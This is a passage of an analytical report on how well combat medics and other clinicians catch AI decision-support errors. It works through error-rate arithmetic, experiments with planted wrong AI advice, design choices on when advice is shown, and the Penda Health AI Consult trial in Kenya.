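In this invented example of how the formula works, an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The medic recognises 50 of the wrong outputs and replaces 40 of those with the right answer, so 60 wrong decisions remain. The medic also rejects 90 of the 900 right outputs. Most of these rejections do no damage, perhaps because a second look leads the medic back to the original answer, but 27 end in a wrong decision. The total is 87 wrong decisions, or 8.7%, compared with 10% for the AI alone.

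If the medic's detection rate falls to 30% and nothing else changes, the medic fixes 24 errors and still creates 27. The final error rate is 10.3%, so the AI would have done slightly better without supervision. This is one way to understand the warning from EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, that including a human is unlikely by itself to prevent harmful outcomes.

With these values, the medic has to detect about 34% of wrong outputs to break even. To cut the AI's error rate in half, from 10% to 5%, the medic would have to detect 96%. A detection rate under 34% is quite possible. In a study by Lyell and colleagues, students caught only about 22% of the dangerous prescriptions that the software failed to flag, compared with about 51% when they worked without the software. The participants were students at a computer, so these figures can't be used as estimates for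 medics.

The values of r and w depend on what kind of answer the tool gives. If an ultrasound tool can only report "fluid" or "no fluid", a medic who rejects its answer is left with the other one. Rejecting a wrong answer therefore always corrects it, and rejecting a right answer always introduces an error, so r and w are both 1. With the other values unchanged, the final error rate rises to 14%. A medic who doubts the tool's answer can avoid this by repeating the scan or calling a physician instead of choosing the opposite answer.

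Telling medics to be more suspicious isn't a solution either. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal-detection problem, in which results depend on how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how much suspicion they need before they act. Suppose the medic in the first example starts overriding at a lower level of suspicion and detects 80% of wrong outputs. In the simplest version of the theory, which assumes that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong outputs, the medic would also reject about 33% of right outputs. The final error rate would rise to 12.5%. To do better, the medic needs better evidence, such as the patient's pulse or a look at the wound.

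*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction between losses from relying on the AI too much or too little and losses from failing to tell when to rely on it. For commanders or ambulance managers reviewing a tool, the number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of safety. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. With the same number of overrides, they could get every decision right by overriding only wrong outputs, or just a third right by overriding only right ones.

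### Comparison with an expert working alone

A supervised tool also has to be compared with the medic working alone. Suppose an unaided medic gives 15% of casualties the wrong triage category, close to the 16% in the disaster exercises that Carenzo and colleagues pooled, although their participants weren't medics. With a final error rate of 8.7%, the medic and AI together do better than either alone, which Gaube and colleagues call synergy. At 10.3%, they still do better than the medic alone, but worse than the AI alone.

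But a medic who gets only 6% of decisions wrong when working alone would make more mistakes with the tool in both examples, so the tool would have to save enough time to justify the extra ones. A trial that compared only the supervised tool with the unsupervised one would not show this increase.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out the irony that developers often build AI systems to improve on human experts and then have those same experts supervise the systems. A medic who makes more errors than the AI can still correct it if the two err on different casualties. For example, the medic may misjudge a quiet patient whom the sensors identify correctly, but notice a wound on another casualty that the camera missed.

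The formula also counts every wrong decision equally, although undertriage is usually more dangerous than overtriage. A medic whose false overrides mostly move people up the queue may therefore do more good than the final error rate suggests, at least while the queue is short.

### Why rare errors are hard to supervise

A more accurate AI leaves the medic fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to reject by mistake. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the medic rejects half of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones. The medic then makes 10 justified overrides and 49 mistaken ones, so only about one override in six is justified.

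If r and w keep their earlier values, the medic fixes 8 of the 20 wrong outputs but creates about 15 new errors by overriding correct ones, which leaves about 27 wrong decisions. The false override rate would have to fall below 2.7% for the medic to break even.

The required detection rate is (1 − e)·f·w / (e·r). This table lists it for tools of different quality, again with r = 0.8 and w = 0.3.

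| AI's error rate | Detection rate needed to break even, if the medic rejects 10% of right outputs | The same, if the medic rejects 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 8% |
| 10% | 34% | 17% |
| 5% | 71% | 36% |
| 2% | Impossible | 92% |

Even an inattentive medic is useful when the AI tool is poor, but supervising a good tool requires a medic who is observant and very reluctant to override it without strong evidence. This is made harder because medics tend to become complacent with a reliable tool, so they catch a smaller share of its errors when they need to catch a larger one.

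The medic also gets little practice at catching errors. Someone who sees ten outputs per shift, 2% of them wrong, will meet a wrong output about once every five shifts and catch one about once every ten. The same medic will override a correct output about every other shift. If supervisors point out these false overrides as mistakes, the medic may reasonably conclude that overriding the AI is a bad idea.

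A unit may still have reason to keep the medic when a tool reaches 98% accuracy, because the few remaining errors may be the most dangerous ones. If the 8 errors the medic fixes are missed bleeds and the 15 the medic introduces are minor injuries moved up the queue, most units would accept the exchange. To decide, a unit needs to know which kinds of error the medic fixes and creates, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

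### What the checks cost in time

The formula doesn't include the time spent on checking. After a large explosion, two medics have 24 casualties, and the tablet has assigned each a triage category. If a check takes 30 seconds, each medic needs six minutes to check 12 casualties, not counting the time to walk between them, move clothing or treat anyone. A casualty with a severed artery may not survive that long without treatment.

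Together, the two medics spend 12 minutes checking. If the AI is wrong about 10% of casualties, it makes two or three errors, and medics who detect 50% of errors will catch about one. Each caught error therefore takes roughly ten minutes of a medic's time. That time may be well spent if the error is an untreated bleed, but poorly spent if it is a bruised arm ranked too high.

Casualties' conditions also change. If the tablet updates its categories every ten minutes and the medics check every update, checking will take 60% of their time. They will skip some checks or do them faster, and faster checks probably catch a smaller share of errors. The checks that add the least work are those already part of treatment, such as feeling a pulse while putting on a dressing.

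### When the expert and the AI rely on the same faulty reading

A medic who checks an output against the same faulty sensor will share the AI's error, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

In a modified version of the earlier example, 10 of every 100 outputs are wrong, six because of faulty sensor readings and four because the AI drew a bad conclusion from good readings. A medic who relies on the screen can catch only those last four, and perhaps recognises three. The detection rate is then 30%, and the final error rate is again 10.3%. If the medic also feels the pulse and counts the breaths, and so catches three of the six sensor errors, the detection rate doubles to 60%. The final error rate falls to 7.9%, provided that false overrides don't increase.

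Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that moving halfway towards advice is generally reasonable if the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. When the medic and the AI have used the same reading, their estimates aren't independent, and moving halfway makes the medic more confident without correcting anything.

Experiments can overlook shared errors too. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance when a person abandons a right answer after receiving wrong advice. If the person and the AI agree from the start, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the advice. A study that reports only over-reliance therefore omits cases where both made the same mistake, which may be the hardest errors to catch in the field.

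Repeating a measurement helps only if the second reading can avoid the fault in the first. The same sensor clipped to the same cold finger will probably give the same wrong number. Using a different finger is a better test, and having the medic count the casualty's breaths is better still because the count doesn't depend on the sensor.

### Errors a medic can see, and errors that stay hidden

Some AI errors are obvious to anyone beside the casualty, such as when the tablet records a wound on the right leg but the left leg is bleeding. Other outputs describe the inside of the body or predict what will happen to the casualty, and there may be nothing at the scene that could prove them wrong.

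| AI error | What the medic can check | Can the medic catch it at the scene? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong injury site | The wound itself | Yes, after removing the clothing |
| A tourniquet recorded as working while the limb still bleeds | The wound and the pulse below the tourniquet | Yes |
| Wrong breathing rate from a loose sensor | The movement of the chest | Yes, with enough time to count |
| Ultrasound wrongly read as "no fluid" | The image, or a second scan | Only if the medic can read ultrasound, and not always then |
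| Wrong forecast of internal bleeding | Pulse, skin, alertness and changes over time | Usually not when the forecast appears |

A wrong forecast of internal bleeding is the clearest example of a hidden error. The body can compensate for early blood loss by narrowing blood vessels and making the heart beat faster, so blood pressure may stay normal for a while. Bignami and colleagues describe the compensatory reserve index, which software calculates from the shape of the pulse wave. It can detect circulatory problems earlier than ordinary vital signs do. A normal pulse and blood pressure therefore neither disprove a forecast of bleeding nor confirm a reassuring one.

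The medic can't rely on the tool's published accuracy either. Bignami and colleagues discuss a review of 25 models that predict bleeding or the need for transfusion. Some scored above 0.9, which means that they ranked a randomly chosen patient who had the problem above one who didn't more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score doesn't show how many warnings will be false in a particular unit. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that a usually reliable system may continue to make confident predictions about cases unlike those in its training data. A high confidence figure on the screen is therefore weak evidence that the prediction is right when the casualty or the injury is unusual.

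Treatment can also hide whether the AI was right. Suppose the tool warns of internal bleeding, the medic gives blood and the casualty remains stable. The warning may have been right and the transfusion may have helped, or the casualty may never have been bleeding internally. Without a scan or an operation, the medic can't tell which.

An average detection rate can hide this difference between errors. Suppose 50 of 100 wrong outputs are visible at the scene. A medic who catches 45 of those and 5 of the others has a detection rate of 50%, as in the first example. But 45 of the 50 missed errors aren't visible at the scene, and closer attention to wounds and sensors will hardly reduce that number. Silent deployment or case review is more likely to reveal them.

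## Experiments in which clinicians were given wrong AI advice

To measure how often clinicians catch an AI's errors, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong. In ordinary care, nobody knows this until later, if ever. Most experimenters therefore write the wrong advice themselves, mix it with correct advice, and record how clinicians respond to each.

The results differ widely. In one experiment, intensive care doctors stopped more than four out of five dangerous recommendations. In another, nurses and nursing students were far worse at assessing patients with a misleading AI than with no AI. The experiments differed in the participants' training, what they could examine and how extreme the AI's errors were. None of the experiments described here tested medics.

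### Dangerous doses at a simulated bedside

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues asked 38 intensive care doctors to treat six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patients were mannequins in a London simulation suite. Each doctor could examine the mannequin, read a working monitor and a paper chart, and question a researcher who played the nurse.

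The doctor first chose hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw the AI's doses on a screen and could revise their own. Finally, the doctor took an on-the-loop role and said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its doses automatically.

The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves rather than using a real AI. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. The unsafe ones were extreme, such as a dramatic increase in the vasopressor for a patient who already had high blood pressure and leaky heart valves. The first case was always safe, so that the doctors began with some trust in the tool. They had about seven minutes per case and no pressure to hurry.

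The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Festor and colleagues also give a figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations, which counts requests for a senior colleague's opinion as rejections. The 92% isn't directly comparable with the 29%, which excludes these requests. Doctors also asked for senior help after 36% of safe recommendations.

The doctors overrode 29% of the safe recommendations, but some of these overrides may have been reasonable, because sepsis has no agreed best dose and the doctors chose widely different doses from the same information. Even so, this false override rate would be a problem with a more reliable tool. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and the doctors behaved the same way, they would stop about 17 unsafe recommendations and 284 safe ones.

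Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for half of the doctors, recorded where they looked. The doctors looked at the AI screen more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, but they didn't look more at the AI's explanation or go back more often to the monitor, the chart or the patient. They probably recognised the unsafe doses by comparing them with the ones they had just chosen. The errors were also fairly obvious. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports that other doctors who tried the cases beforehand agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time.

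In one of the two unsafe cases, the "nurse" then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. These attempts failed 95% of the time, but two junior doctors who had meant to stop an unsafe dose agreed to let it through. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). With those requests included, junior doctors stopped or escalated about as many unsafe doses as senior doctors. A junior medic without a radio link would not be able to get that second opinion.

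### Nurses with a misleading early warning

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, which the three researchers published in *npj Digital Medicine*. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. A display showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results.

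The participants worked under four conditions: no AI help, an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI notes that highlighted relevant data, or both. They rated their concern for each patient on a ten-point scale. A good rating was high for patients heading for an emergency and low for the others. The AI's predictions ranged from very accurate to badly misleading, and the researchers analysed these cases separately.

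Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) puts the gain at 50% to 60% and also reports a loss of more than 100% when the algorithm was most wrong. These percentages describe how well the ratings matched the patients' condition, so they can't be used as detection rates.

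Nurses and the AI seemed to have different weaknesses. The AI did poorly on some cases that nurses handled easily on their own, so nurses could have corrected its errors there. But when they saw a misleading prediction, they got those cases wrong too, and rated emergencies as non-emergencies.

Follow-up analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that the nurses couldn't reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, and that the prediction changed how they thought about the patient. Morey and colleagues don't attribute the nurses' errors to laziness or to deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. If they are right, telling people to check more carefully won't help much.

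This is why the group wants developers to test systems on cases where the AI gives misleading advice. Suppose a nurse working alone correctly judges 72 of the 90 patients the AI will get right and 8 of the 10 it will get wrong. With the AI, the nurse correctly judges 85 of the 90 but only 2 of the 10. The total rises from 80 to 87, so the tool would look beneficial in a trial that reported only the total. But among the 10 patients the AI gets wrong, the nurse's errors rise from two to eight.

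The group's method, called Joint Activity Testing, tests people and AI together and reports separately on cases where the AI does well, poorly and somewhere in between. A hospital or army unit can then weight the results by how often it expects each kind of case. This largely corrects for a test set full of misleading cases, which could otherwise make a tool look more dangerous than it is in daily use. Morey and colleagues also advise against just patching each fault that a test uncovers. No test finds every fault, so they want developers to help staff recover from unforeseen failures. They acknowledge that their method is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone.

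The experiment included twelve licensed nurses, too few to show how experienced staff respond, and none of the participants could examine a patient.

### How far experience protects

In the mammogram experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists lost almost half their accuracy when the suggestion was wrong, and less experienced ones lost even more. The least experienced rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The middle group's accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8%. These figures compare correct advice with wrong advice and don't show how accurate the radiologists would have been without any.

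Experience also helped in an experiment with 223 physicians and nurses, which Tajima (2026) summarises in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*. The participants looked for maceration, the softening of skin by moisture around a wound. Correct AI advice multiplied the odds of a correct answer by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of being right to about 91%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong advice pushed accuracy below the level participants reached without AI. People with longer work experience were less likely to follow the wrong advice.

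In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, primary care physicians and medical students judged photographs of eardrums for ear infections. Wrong AI suggestions lowered accuracy overall but didn't mislead the most experienced physicians.

Morey and colleagues are less optimistic, concluding that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistake. The findings may be compatible if skill at the particular task protects people more than total years at work. In that case, years of packing wounds would do little to protect a medic against a wrong ultrasound reading.

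Wrong advice can also mislead when it comes from a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and co-workers in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI. Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI. A medic might therefore follow wrong advice from a physician on the radio as readily as wrong advice from an AI on a tablet. Researchers who want to attribute errors to AI in particular need to include a comparison with human advice in their trials.

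### Whether explanations expose the error

A common proposal is to have the AI explain its predictions so that clinicians can see when its reasoning is bad. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) is a well-known test of this idea, based on a survey of hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians were randomly assigned to see the AI's predictions with explanations, and 231 to see the predictions alone.

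Each clinician read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was the cause. Two cases came without AI predictions, to measure the clinicians' accuracy on their own (Physician's Weekly, 2023). Six others came with predictions, some from a standard model and some from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Such a model makes the same mistake whenever a patient has a certain characteristic, such as being over 80.

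Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that standard AI predictions with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points above their unaided level. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations didn't prevent the drop. Some explanations highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Clinicians still followed the AI's conclusions after seeing these explanations.

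Most later research has found similar results. In Morey's experiment, adding the AI's notes to its prediction made no significant difference. Rayo, one of the researchers, said the prediction, a solid red bar on the display, "swept everything else away". The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the AI raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain wasn't statistically significant. The study measured overall benefit, so it doesn't show whether the map helped when the AI was wrong.

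Language models have made explanations more persuasive, because they write fluent reasons for wrong answers as easily as for right ones. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Physicians may be vulnerable too. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and others in which a language model's explanations made physicians agree more with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

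The most detailed recent evidence concerns explanations with references. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks or case reports, and judged whether the passages supported it, after which they could change their own answers. The researchers planted no errors, so the wrong AI answers were the model's own mistakes.

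Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Because of the AI's advice, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time on average, but this rate varied widely.

| Situation | Physician thought a passage supported the model's answer | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
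| Physician wrong, model right: physician switched to the model's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

By majority judgement, the model was right on 92.9% of questions where at least one passage supported its answer and on 65.8% where none did, so checking for support helped the physicians decide when to trust it. Checking offered little protection, however, when a real passage seemed to support a wrong answer.

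The comparison of wrong answers is based on only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't assign the support at random. A physician who already found the model's answer convincing may have been more willing to see support in the passage, so the passage may not have caused all of the difference.

A medic could meet the same problem when a tablet suggests a treatment and quotes a sentence from the TCCC guidelines. The sentence may be genuine and still not apply to the casualty, so confirming that it exists is weak evidence that the treatment is right. The reference is most useful if the medic checks the rule's conditions, such as the casualty's signs or the time since the tourniquet went on.

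### From these experiments to the field

Separate searches of PubMed, the main index of medical research, found no experiment that gave paramedics or emergency physicians deliberately wrong AI advice. None of the studies above included combat medics. Such research may exist elsewhere, but how often medics catch AI errors is not yet known. Research with emergency physicians has looked at how much AI helps them. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports a gain of 42.6 points for emergency specialists on subtle cases of air around the lung, but this doesn't show how many wrong outputs they would have caught.

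Medics will probably do better than people who read written cases, because they can feel for a pulse or look under a jacket. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* acknowledges that an artificial case can't reproduce visible distress, skin changes or the findings of an examination. Morey's participants had only the display, so they couldn't collect new evidence against a misleading prediction. The doctors in Festor's experiment could examine something resembling a patient, and they caught most of the errors.

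But written cases also make part of the work easier, because they supply the facts. Festor's doctors had examined the patient and chosen their own dose before they saw the AI's advice. They also had several minutes for one patient while nobody else needed them. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation couldn't fully recreate the competing priorities and time pressure of a real intensive care unit. Reading the advice also takes time. In a trial cited in *AI Consilium*, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

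The 83% figure is therefore probably optimistic for errors that a medic can see, and it applies to a medic who has one casualty and a few minutes. Forecasts of hidden bleeding are more like the predictions in Morey's experiment, because the medic may have little besides the monitor to check them against. Medics will probably miss many of the wrong forecasts.

The high share of wrong outputs in these experiments is another reason for caution. In the mammogram study, 12 of the 40 outputs after the opening ten were wrong, as were two of six in Festor's. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, a Japanese study with written cases, the AI's list lacked the right diagnosis in eight of 16. High error rates keep experiments practical, since at a rate of 2% experimenters would need 5,000 outputs to observe 100 errors. But frequent bad advice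 may keep people alert, so they could catch a smaller share of errors in daily use with a reliable tool.

Planted errors may also differ in kind from natural ones. Festor and colleagues say their extreme doses could have inflated the doctors' performance. Natural errors may be subtler, or may involve difficult patients whom the clinician would also misjudge. Chanda's study used natural errors, and physicians who had started with the right answer resisted about two-thirds of them. The heart-tracing study in *Black Box Warning* examined natural errors in real care, and clinicians accepted a quarter of the software's wrong diagnoses. Those clinicians could look at the tracing themselves, which isn't possible with a bare risk score.

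Students make up nearly all of Morey's sample and all of Teng's. They may be a fair substitute for newly qualified medics reading an unfamiliar display, but a poor one for experienced medics looking at a wound. The choice of participants also matters in Tajima's model. Tajima estimates that an AI must be at least 89% accurate to keep errors below 10% when novice nurses use it for complex tasks. But the data on how far people rely on AI came from members of the public who used software to predict whether speed daters would want to meet again, so Tajima presents the threshold as illustrative.

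An ambulance service or army unit could get a more relevant figure from its own exercises. The organisers already know which injuries each actor is portraying, so they could insert a few wrong triage categories into the tablet's outputs and count how many the medics correct. They should also count how many right categories the medics change, and run some of the exercise without the tablet for comparison.

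## How the timing and form of advice change what the expert catches

A medic may catch more or fewer of the same AI tool's errors depending on when and how the tool presents its output. Designers decide whether the tool recommends an action or only organises the patient's information, and whether this appears before or after the medic has decided. The tool may present output for every case or only when its answer differs from the medic's. It may also show a confidence estimate, or give no answer when the data are poor. These choices affect how many errors the medic catches, how often the medic rejects correct advice, and how long the decision takes, and improving one often makes another worse.

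Researchers have tested the timing and form of advice mainly on hospital and clinic staff, and on people with no medical training. The results show the likely direction of a design's effect on medics, but not its size.

### A recommendation or only organised information

Mastrianni and colleagues compared the two in emergencies similar to those a medic faces. Thirty-five surgeons, physicians and advanced practice providers from six US health systems each judged 12 simulated cases online. The researchers took the cases from records of injured children at a Washington hospital, choosing ones in which the right treatment was hard to determine. A recorded voice gave the ambulance report and examination findings in about 90 seconds. Providers had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or other urgent treatment.

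Each provider judged three cases without AI. In three others, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal and changing values. In the remaining six, the display also gave a risk estimate and two recommendations, one on transfusion and one on surgery, after the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI and gave each provider three wrong recommendations out of 12.

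Information with recommendations multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.8 compared with no AI, which would raise a 50% chance of being right to about 64%. Information alone didn't significantly improve the odds. But the difference between the two displays wasn't significant, so the experiment doesn't show that recommendations are better than information alone. Neither display slowed the providers.

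The recommendation was wrong in 102 decisions. In 31 of these, the provider had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. In the other 71, the provider's final answer was right 36 times and wrong 34 times, and the provider ran out of time in one. When the recommendation was right and appeared in time, 132 of 203 final answers were right. Mastrianni and colleagues did not find that the recommendation's correctness significantly affected providers' accuracy, but with so few wrong recommendations they could have missed a moderate effect.

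For 29 of the 36 right answers, the provider had already chosen that answer and kept it, perhaps without reading the recommendation, so the 36 can't all be counted as detected errors.

Eighteen providers said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency physician found a conflicting recommendation useful even when it was wrong, because it made the physician stop and think. A surgeon found the same experience "discomfiting". Some providers distrusted advice from a system when they didn't know how it was trained. Others worried that rejecting a recommendation could cause legal trouble or distrust within the team, and one surgical resident expected to be more afraid than a senior doctor to go against the AI.

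The providers worried less about the organised information, which one called "pretty objective". Their trust may be misplaced, because a summary can mislead by what it highlights or omits. If a soldier has a visible forearm wound and a hidden groin wound, a neat list of normal readings and one minor injury is as dangerous as a yellow label. The list is also harder to audit, because the medic has no recommendation to override and the log will contain no disagreement. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that displays should also show what is missing. With a line reading "groin not examined", the medic would know where to look.

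### Before or after the clinician's own decision

People under time pressure tend to stick to whichever judgement came first, their own or the AI's. Psychologists call this anchoring. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) explains that people adjust away from the first piece of information they get, and may stop adjusting too early when they are in a hurry.

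In the two experiments described earlier, Rastogi's team found this effect in a task about student performance, and Cao's team found it in spatial and counting problems. Mastrianni and colleagues also discuss a third experiment, in which Swaroop's team compared both orders in a medication-choice task. Under time pressure, participants who saw the advice first answered faster than the others and about as accurately.

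No participant in these three experiments was an expert in the task. A medic who has triaged hundreds of people may form a stronger first impression, which could protect against wrong advice but also make good advice easier to dismiss.

Mastrianni's own experiment gives some idea of what experts do when they decide first, because many of the providers had answered before the recommendation appeared. Deciding first protected them from bad advice but also kept them from using most of the good advice. They abandoned only two of 31 right answers when a wrong recommendation appeared, and corrected only 15 of 66 wrong answers when a right one appeared.

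Providers who had not yet answered when a wrong recommendation appeared did worse, with six right answers and six wrong ones. Twelve decisions are very few, and these providers may have waited because they found the case difficult, so their errors can't all be attributed to the recommendation.

Showing the advice first saves time and probably makes medics less likely to override correct advice, but a hurried medic will catch fewer of the AI's errors. If medics judge the case before seeing the advice, wrong advice does less harm, but correct advice also helps less. The better order depends on whether the medic or the tool makes more mistakes on that kind of casualty. The medic should usually decide first when the wound is visible. When the tool is forecasting hidden bleeding, the medic may be unable to make a reliable judgement alone, so there is less reason to delay the advice.

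In an emergency, the designer doesn't fully control whether advice arrives before the medic decides. A hospital computer can analyse an X-ray before the radiologist opens it, but a tablet beside a casualty receives the pulse and breathing rate at about the same time as the medic. Early advice can still change the plan but uses less information, while later advice may be more accurate but come too late to have any effect. In Mastrianni's experiment, providers chose about half of their first answers before they heard the examination findings, and they had finished with 134 of the 408 decisions before the recommendation appeared.

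### Making people think before they see the advice

Some designers make users think before they see the software's advice, an approach known as cognitive forcing. The software may delay its advice or require a provisional answer first. Emergency departments use a similar method without AI, called the diagnostic timeout, in which staff stop and reconsider a diagnosis before acting on it.

However, according to the research Mastrianni and colleagues review, hiding the advice until later can make people accept less of it, whether it is right or wrong. When that happens, both detection and false overrides rise in the earlier formula for the final error rate. In the first worked example, a detection rate of 50% and a false override rate of 10% left 8.7% of decisions wrong. If the delay raises detection to 60% and false overrides to 15%, the final error rate increases to about 9.3%. Detection would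 have to reach 67% to offset the extra false overrides.

Users also tend to find such systems less useful. In one study, eye doctors disliked having to justify certain decisions because it added steps to their work.

A medic who is already examining a casualty can form an opinion before looking at the tablet with little delay, but entering the opinion takes time. If it takes ten seconds, the delay hardly matters for a single casualty. For the 24 casualties of the explosion described earlier, it would add four minutes to the two medics' combined 12 minutes of checks.

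A unit could save time by requiring medics to give a provisional answer only for casualties the tool ranks as able to wait, where a missed injury is most dangerous. The tablet would also have to ask about some urgent casualties, chosen at random. Otherwise medics would soon learn that a request means the tool has ranked the casualty "yellow" or "green", and their first judgement would no longer be independent.

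When a remote physician directs care, the medic can describe the casualty before reading out the AI's output. The physician can then form an independent opinion with almost no added time, because only the order of the report changes.

### Advice only when the tool finds a problem

A tool that alerts users only when it finds a problem takes up less of their attention. The largest test of this design took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly have fevers, coughs and other everyday complaints, so the results provide little evidence about trauma. But its staff, like medics, treat patients without a physician beside them. They are clinical officers, with three years of academic training and a one-year internship.

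The tool, AI Consult, reverses the usual roles by having a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, check each decision the clinical officer makes. When the officer finishes entering a diagnosis or prescription, for example, the software reviews the record and responds in about three seconds. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice the officer may open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but doesn't have to change anything.

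*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this timing. Officers had to request advice from an earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda added the green tick later still, as officers without it waited in case a warning was coming.

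Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool then rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Roughly 29% of their visits had a diagnostic error, compared with roughly 35% for clinicians without the tool, and roughly 49% had a treatment error, compared with roughly 57%.

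The alerts had little effect at first. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, partly because the software was slow. Penda made it faster, coached the clinicians and showed them how their own rates compared with their colleagues'. The share then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

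An army unit should be careful about copying that score, because rightly rejecting a bad alert affects it in the same way as ignoring a good one. Medics who want a better score will accept more alerts, so they will override fewer good alerts but also catch fewer bad ones.

The green tick was also an unreliable sign that treatment was correct. Physicians rated 34% of visits whose final treatment check was green as containing a treatment error, compared with 68% of those left in red. A tool that alerts clinicians only when it finds a problem can't help when it makes the same mistake they do, and they may take the lack of an alert as confirmation. In the field, this could also mean that the tablet has lost its connection, so medics need a signal that the check took place, worded as "checked" rather than "correct".

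Clinicians with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, while those without it spent 13.0. An extra three minutes is manageable in a clinic but could be fatal when ten casualties are waiting.

The study has two important weaknesses. OpenAI funded it, and several OpenAI employees are co-authors. The physicians also judged written notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in the notes and not in the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance.

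### The later trial in Kenya

An independent team then tested AI Consult in a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 (NIHR Birmingham BRC, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, 2026). Two of the co-authors, however, hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI supplied computing credits and technical help for the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

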